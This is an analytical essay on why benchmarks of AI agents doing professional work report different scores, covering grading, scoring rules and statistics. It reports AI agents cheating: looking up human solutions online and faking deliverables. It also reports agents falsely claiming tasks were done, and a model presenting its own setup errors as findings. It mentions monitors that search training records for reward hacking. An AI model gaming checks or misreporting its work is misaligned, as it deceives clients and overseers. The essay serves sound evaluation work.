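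| | Experts accept | Experts reject |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score of 90% or more | 12 | 8 |
| Rubric score below 90% | 2 | 28 |

An expert should now apply the rubric to each of the eight rejected deliverables with high scores. If the expert also gives a high score, the rubric omits whatever made the work unacceptable. If the expert's score is much lower, the rubric is adequate and the model grader applied it badly. The two accepted deliverables with low scores may have lost points on criteria that clients don't care about.

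Because experts' time is limited, model graders can help choose which deliverables they review. A strong model can judge the same deliverables with and without the rubric, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, and experts can start with those on which its verdicts differ. But the bathroom picture will mislead a model that can't open the 3D file, with or without the rubric, so experts should also review some deliverables chosen at random.

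Finally, somebody should read the work that scored highest. A top score can come from excellent work, a mistake in the agent's favour or both, so such mistakes are more common among top-scoring work than in a random sample. Reading one deliverable at a time may not be enough, because a single tidy summary looks harmless. When Wang and colleagues used models to look for reward hacking in training records, a monitor that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases, while an agent that compared early answers with late ones found all six. The equivalent for a benchmark is to compare a new model's best deliverables with its predecessor's and look for features that have suddenly become common.

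### What to do with runs that cheat

Some agents pass in ways the designer did not mean to allow. In the 2025 comparison, METR found several runs where the agent had looked up the human programmer's solution online. It excluded those runs, then checked the other runs on the same tasks by hand and found a few more cases.

Excluding such runs is only one of the possible rules, and the choice can change the result a great deal. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks. It completes 50 honestly, passes another 20 by cheating and fails the remaining 30:

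| Rule for the 20 cheating runs | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 70/100 = 70% |
| Exclude them | 50/80 = 62.5% |
| Count them as failures | 50/100 = 50% |

If a competitor scores 60% without cheating, the first agent wins under two of the rules and loses under the third. A team therefore has to choose the rule before the first run, because choosing it after seeing the results also means choosing the winner, even if the team has a good reason for its choice.

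If runs in which the agent cheated count as successes, the score measures how well the agent can get past the check. Excluding them assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, because the agent might have completed some of the tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't existed. If the budget allows, the fairest solution is to close the loophole and rerun those tasks for every agent in the comparison.

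For a benchmark of professional work, it seems best to score a faked result as a failure by default. A client who needs a render of their flat can't use a faked one, even if the agent might have been able to produce a real one.

The rule also has to define cheating, which is harder for open-ended work than for code. Using an image generator is normal for a poster, but not when the client needs a view of a particular room. Looking up building regulations online is part of an architect's job, but downloading the freelancer's finished plan is not. The benchmark's designer can list such cases in advance and have two people decide the doubtful ones without knowing which model did the work. If the number of cheating runs is published with the score, readers who prefer another rule can recalculate the result.

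## Why benchmarks of similar work report different scores

In the autumn of 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% on APEX-Agents and 12% on GDPx, which are both benchmarks of professional work. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 slightly ahead of it on APEX-Agents. Its GDPx score was the highest that Kan and colleagues measured. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models scored 65% on the work of their own organisation, Epoch AI. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* and *AA-Briefcase v1.1* give Elo ratings instead of percentages.

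The table lists the leading scores, with GDPval's original result for comparison:

| Benchmark | Leading score | Model and date | What it measures | Grader | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 75.5% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, September 2026 | Multi-hour tasks in banking, consulting and law | Not stated beside the score | Mercor |
| Epoch Automation Reports | 65% | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 | Average share of rubric items met | Epoch AI, by its standards for staff | Epoch AI |
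| Remote Labor Index (RLI) | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | Share of projects that a client would accept | Human evaluators | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| GDPx | 12% | Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026 | Success in a single attempt | Not stated beside the score | SemiAnalysis |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | Elo 1866 | Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026 | Comparisons between models | A model, at least in an earlier version | Artificial Analysis |
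| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Elo 1811 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, December 2026 | Rubric results and comparisons between models | Not stated beside the score | Artificial Analysis |
| GDPval | 47.6% | Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025 | Wins and ties against professionals | Human experts | OpenAI |

Elo ratings can't always be compared even within one benchmark. Artificial Analysis (2026) re-anchored the GDPval-AA scale in September 2026, so lower ratings after that don't mean that models got worse. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, had a rating of 1890 in June, which is higher than the current leader's.

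OpenAI has an internal successor to GDPval, with projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this benchmark. Without the scores, that gain can't be compared with the results in the table.

### Epoch's test on its own work

The study began with one researcher, Anson Ho, who gave AI systems some of his own tasks in early 2026, and the systems failed all of them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes one result, a web interface for an economic model. The interface ran but had too many errors and missing parts to be usable. Ho estimated a 10% chance that AI would succeed at this task on its first try by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027.

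Hong and Burnham then tested six models on 11 tasks. The tasks came from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much context as a new employee would get, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

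Epoch scored the results with rubrics based on what it expects of its staff. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to leave the task to the model. Hong and colleagues don't say in their post who graded the results against the rubrics.

The missing 35% was largely judgment. Models proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. The leading models did better on coding and data analysis, but open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even there.

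Epoch removed one basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the task makes the benchmark more useful for tracking progress but lowers the score. If all tasks count equally, adding a twelfth task with a score of 100% would raise the average from 65% to about 68%.

An average over 11 tasks is also imprecise. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the standard error of its average is 20/√11, or about 6 points, so Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra could differ in ability even though their averages tied. Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and again found none that met the standard for employees.

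### Partial credit or finished work

According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these deliverables if an employee had submitted them. The same work therefore scores 65% with partial credit and 0% if only acceptable work counts. This difference in scoring is enough to explain why Epoch's figure is so much higher than RLI's 15.8%. Under RLI's rule, Epoch's tasks might even look harder than RLI's.

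AA-Briefcase shows the same effect. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric pass rate at the time but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half the criteria.

Two publishers can also use different scoring rules for the same benchmark, so a model can get different scores for the same work. On Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, a task counts only if every check passes, and partial credit is just a diagnostic. Artificial Analysis gives partial credit in its own version unless the agent breaks a guardrail.

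### Context and difficulty

Opus 5.5's scores on APEX-Agents and GDPx are 61.5 points apart, and the contrast is sharpest in the fields that both benchmarks cover. APEX-Agents consists of banking, consulting and legal work, while Kan and colleagues say that nearly every model scored exactly zero on GDPx's finance and legal tasks.

Difficulty is a likely explanation for this gap, since Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time. The scoring rule, time limit and scaffold may also contribute, but the published scores don't show how much. The need to search for context can't explain the gap, because both benchmarks require it.

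GDPx's overall score also depends on how it weights the fields. Under30CEO reports that all eleven count equally. A model that scores 12% overall but zero in finance and law would therefore average nearly 15% (12% × 11/9) in the other nine.

Differences in how much context the prompts give are often cited to explain the gap between GDPval and RLI, but they are probably only part of the reason. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* contrasts GDPval's detailed prompts with RLI's underspecified freelance briefs, yet the RLI team checked every brief and asked the freelancer for anything missing. Within GDPval, Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* found that models did best in jobs whose tasks fit into a prompt and less well in jobs where someone has to work out what a client wants, but those jobs differ in other ways too. The best evidence that context matters is an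 OpenAI experiment in which shortening the prompts lowered GPT-5's win rate.

AA-Briefcase makes models search for context in multi-week projects, but it runs each task separately, and the model doesn't carry over its earlier submissions. This simplifies the work, because an error in the first week can't affect the work of the fourth, as it could in a real project.

### Office documents or drawings and video

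GDPval and RLI both provide the necessary files and compare the model's work with a professional's. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its GDPval comparisons, as Brand and Burnham report, but completed only 2.5% of the RLI projects. Since both scores are for the same model, the difference can't come from the model alone.

Project length doesn't seem to explain the gap. RLI's projects took people about four times as long on average, but the Center for AI Safety found that models are no less successful on RLI projects that take people longer. Models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

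The type of deliverable is a better candidate explanation, because RLI includes 3D models, architectural drawings and video. But the results don't divide simply between text and other media. In the first RLI test, according to Scale AI, the agents' successes were mostly sounds and images, plus a few reports and data projects. Agents did well when creating something from a simple prompt, and badly when a project required complex editing or had a precise brief with many steps. Only a handful of projects succeeded, so this pattern is uncertain.

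The reasons for failure also suggest that producing the right type of file was a smaller problem than producing good work. Scale AI found poor quality in 45.6% of cases, incomplete work in 35.7%, and corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files in 17.6%. Some deliverables had several of these faults. Isolating the effect of file type would require published acceptance rates for current models on each type, with similar briefs.

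### People, models and programs as graders

RLI's model grader gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times as high as human graders did. If RLI had published only the model grader's scores, GPT-5.5's score would appear higher than Fable 5's is now.

GDPval-AA replaced GDPval's human expert graders with a model. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes an earlier version in which Gemini 3 Pro chose the better of two models' deliverables or called a tie. In June 2026, GDPval-AA rated Opus 4.8 121 points above GPT-5.5, which implies an expected score of about 67% in a direct comparison. RLI's human evaluators also accepted more projects from Opus 4.8 (20) than from GPT-5.5 (15). Both benchmarks put the two models in the same order, but two models are too few to validate a grader.

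People and models that grade results can accept an agent's false report that it completed the task. A program that checks the final records avoids this mistake because it ignores the agent's report. Zapier cites an analysis of AutomationBench in which Gemini reported that the task was done in 91% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Opus in 72%.

### Scaffold, attempts and budget

Changing the scaffold can move a score by almost 18 points. ShellBench tests agents on personal tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% on the benchmark in a scaffold called Pi but 38.1% in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lost to it in Claude Code. The choice of model generally affected scores more than the choice of scaffold, though the scaffold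 had a larger effect on stronger models.

A benchmark that requires a model to succeed in three identical runs of a task will report a lower score than one that averages the runs. In the same test, GPT-6 Astra had the best score, but it succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

The effect of budget on scores is harder to isolate. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, at about 5% of Fable's estimated cost. But IBTimes UK notes that the two models ran at different reasoning settings, and that Fable's score covers 113 tasks instead of 122. The leaderboard excluded nine tasks, 7% of the benchmark, because a fallback model was used on them. Including them could change the lead by a few points in either direction.

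That comparison also used partial credit. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that agents completed about one in four of the benchmark's tasks.

### Two models on four benchmarks

If benchmarks differed only in strictness, they would all put the same model ahead. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 show that they don't. The figures for AutomationBench and AA-Briefcase come from Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, and those for APEX-Accounting, a benchmark of accounting tasks, from Mercor:

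| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Automation Reports | 65% | 65% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| APEX-Accounting | 57.9% ± 3.8 | 61.0% ± 3.7 |
| AA-Briefcase | Elo 1562 | Elo 1662 |

Astra leads by ten points on updating records in business apps. Fable leads by 100 Elo points on writing documents from a large collection of files, which gives it an expected score of 64% against Astra. The difference in accounting is within the margins of error. The two models may be good at different kinds of work, but the scaffold and the grader also differ between benchmarks.

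Newer models have since scored higher than both on AutomationBench. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports scores of 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% for Fable 5.2.

### Publishers with something to sell

Mercor and Scale AI sell data and evaluation services to AI developers and publish benchmarks that show what models still lack. Scale AI's staff run RLI's human evaluations, and developers who want a model tested have to contact the company. Mercor also extends public benchmarks with tasks written by its own experts. Opus 5.5 scores 88.5% on the original BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and 60.5% on Mercor's version. Either models have learned the public questions or Mercor's are harder, and in both cases Mercor's tasks are attractive to buyers.

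A commercial interest could affect which tasks a company selects and which results it promotes. That doesn't mean the scores are wrong. Commercial interest also can't easily explain the spread, since Mercor reports the highest percentage in the table and Scale AI one of the lowest.

Other publishers also have an interest in the scores they report. OpenAI reported its GDPval v2 results when it launched the model that did best. Upwork, which earns its money from freelance work, has its own benchmark of 322 completed jobs. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes how expert freelancers wrote between 5 and 20 criteria for each job, and an agent has to meet all the criteria they marked as critical to complete it. Readers who rely on such a score have reason to check whether an outside group has repeated the test.

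### How to read one score

The Scale AI leaderboard gives Fable 5's 15.8% on RLI without a confidence interval, but one is easy to calculate. The score corresponds to 38 successes in 240 projects. Its standard error is

√(0.158 × 0.842 / 240) = 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 20%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for low rates, gives 11.8% to 21.0%.

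Fable 5 completed 18 more projects than Opus 4.8, a lead of 7.5 points. Treating the two results as independent gives a 95% interval of 1.7 to 13.3 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But Fable 5 also had three times the budget, which may account for some of the lead. Opus 4.8 completed only five more projects than GPT-5.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A provisional score can also differ from the final one because it leaves out some projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported a score of 16.1% for Fable 5, or 35 successes in 218 projects. The other 22 projects were missing because the US government had restricted access to the model before the test was finished. If none of the first 218 verdicts changed, Fable completed three of those 22, which makes 38 of 240, or 15.8%.

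The interval covers only chance variation in which tasks were sampled and in how a single run turned out. It doesn't cover grading mistakes, so readers have to check separately how the graders were validated. Scale AI reports 94.4% agreement among RLI's evaluators, but two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The RLI team's second review of accepted and rejected deliverables is better evidence, but it dates from 2025, when almost nothing passed, and should be repeated now that evaluators accept one project in six.

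Mercor publishes a margin of error for APEX-Agents. Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5%, with a margin of 4.7 points, and Opus 5.5's 73.5% is well within that margin. But a buyer would also need to know who graded the work, and whether 75.5% is the share of tasks finished or of criteria met.

How useful a success is to a client depends on that rule. On RLI, Fable 5 produces acceptable work on about one project in six, but the client doesn't know in advance which one, so someone has to check all six. The flat with the new bathroom is one of the failures. The Center for AI Safety presents Fable 5's floor plan and bathroom render as clear improvements on earlier models' work, but says a client would not accept them as finished work.
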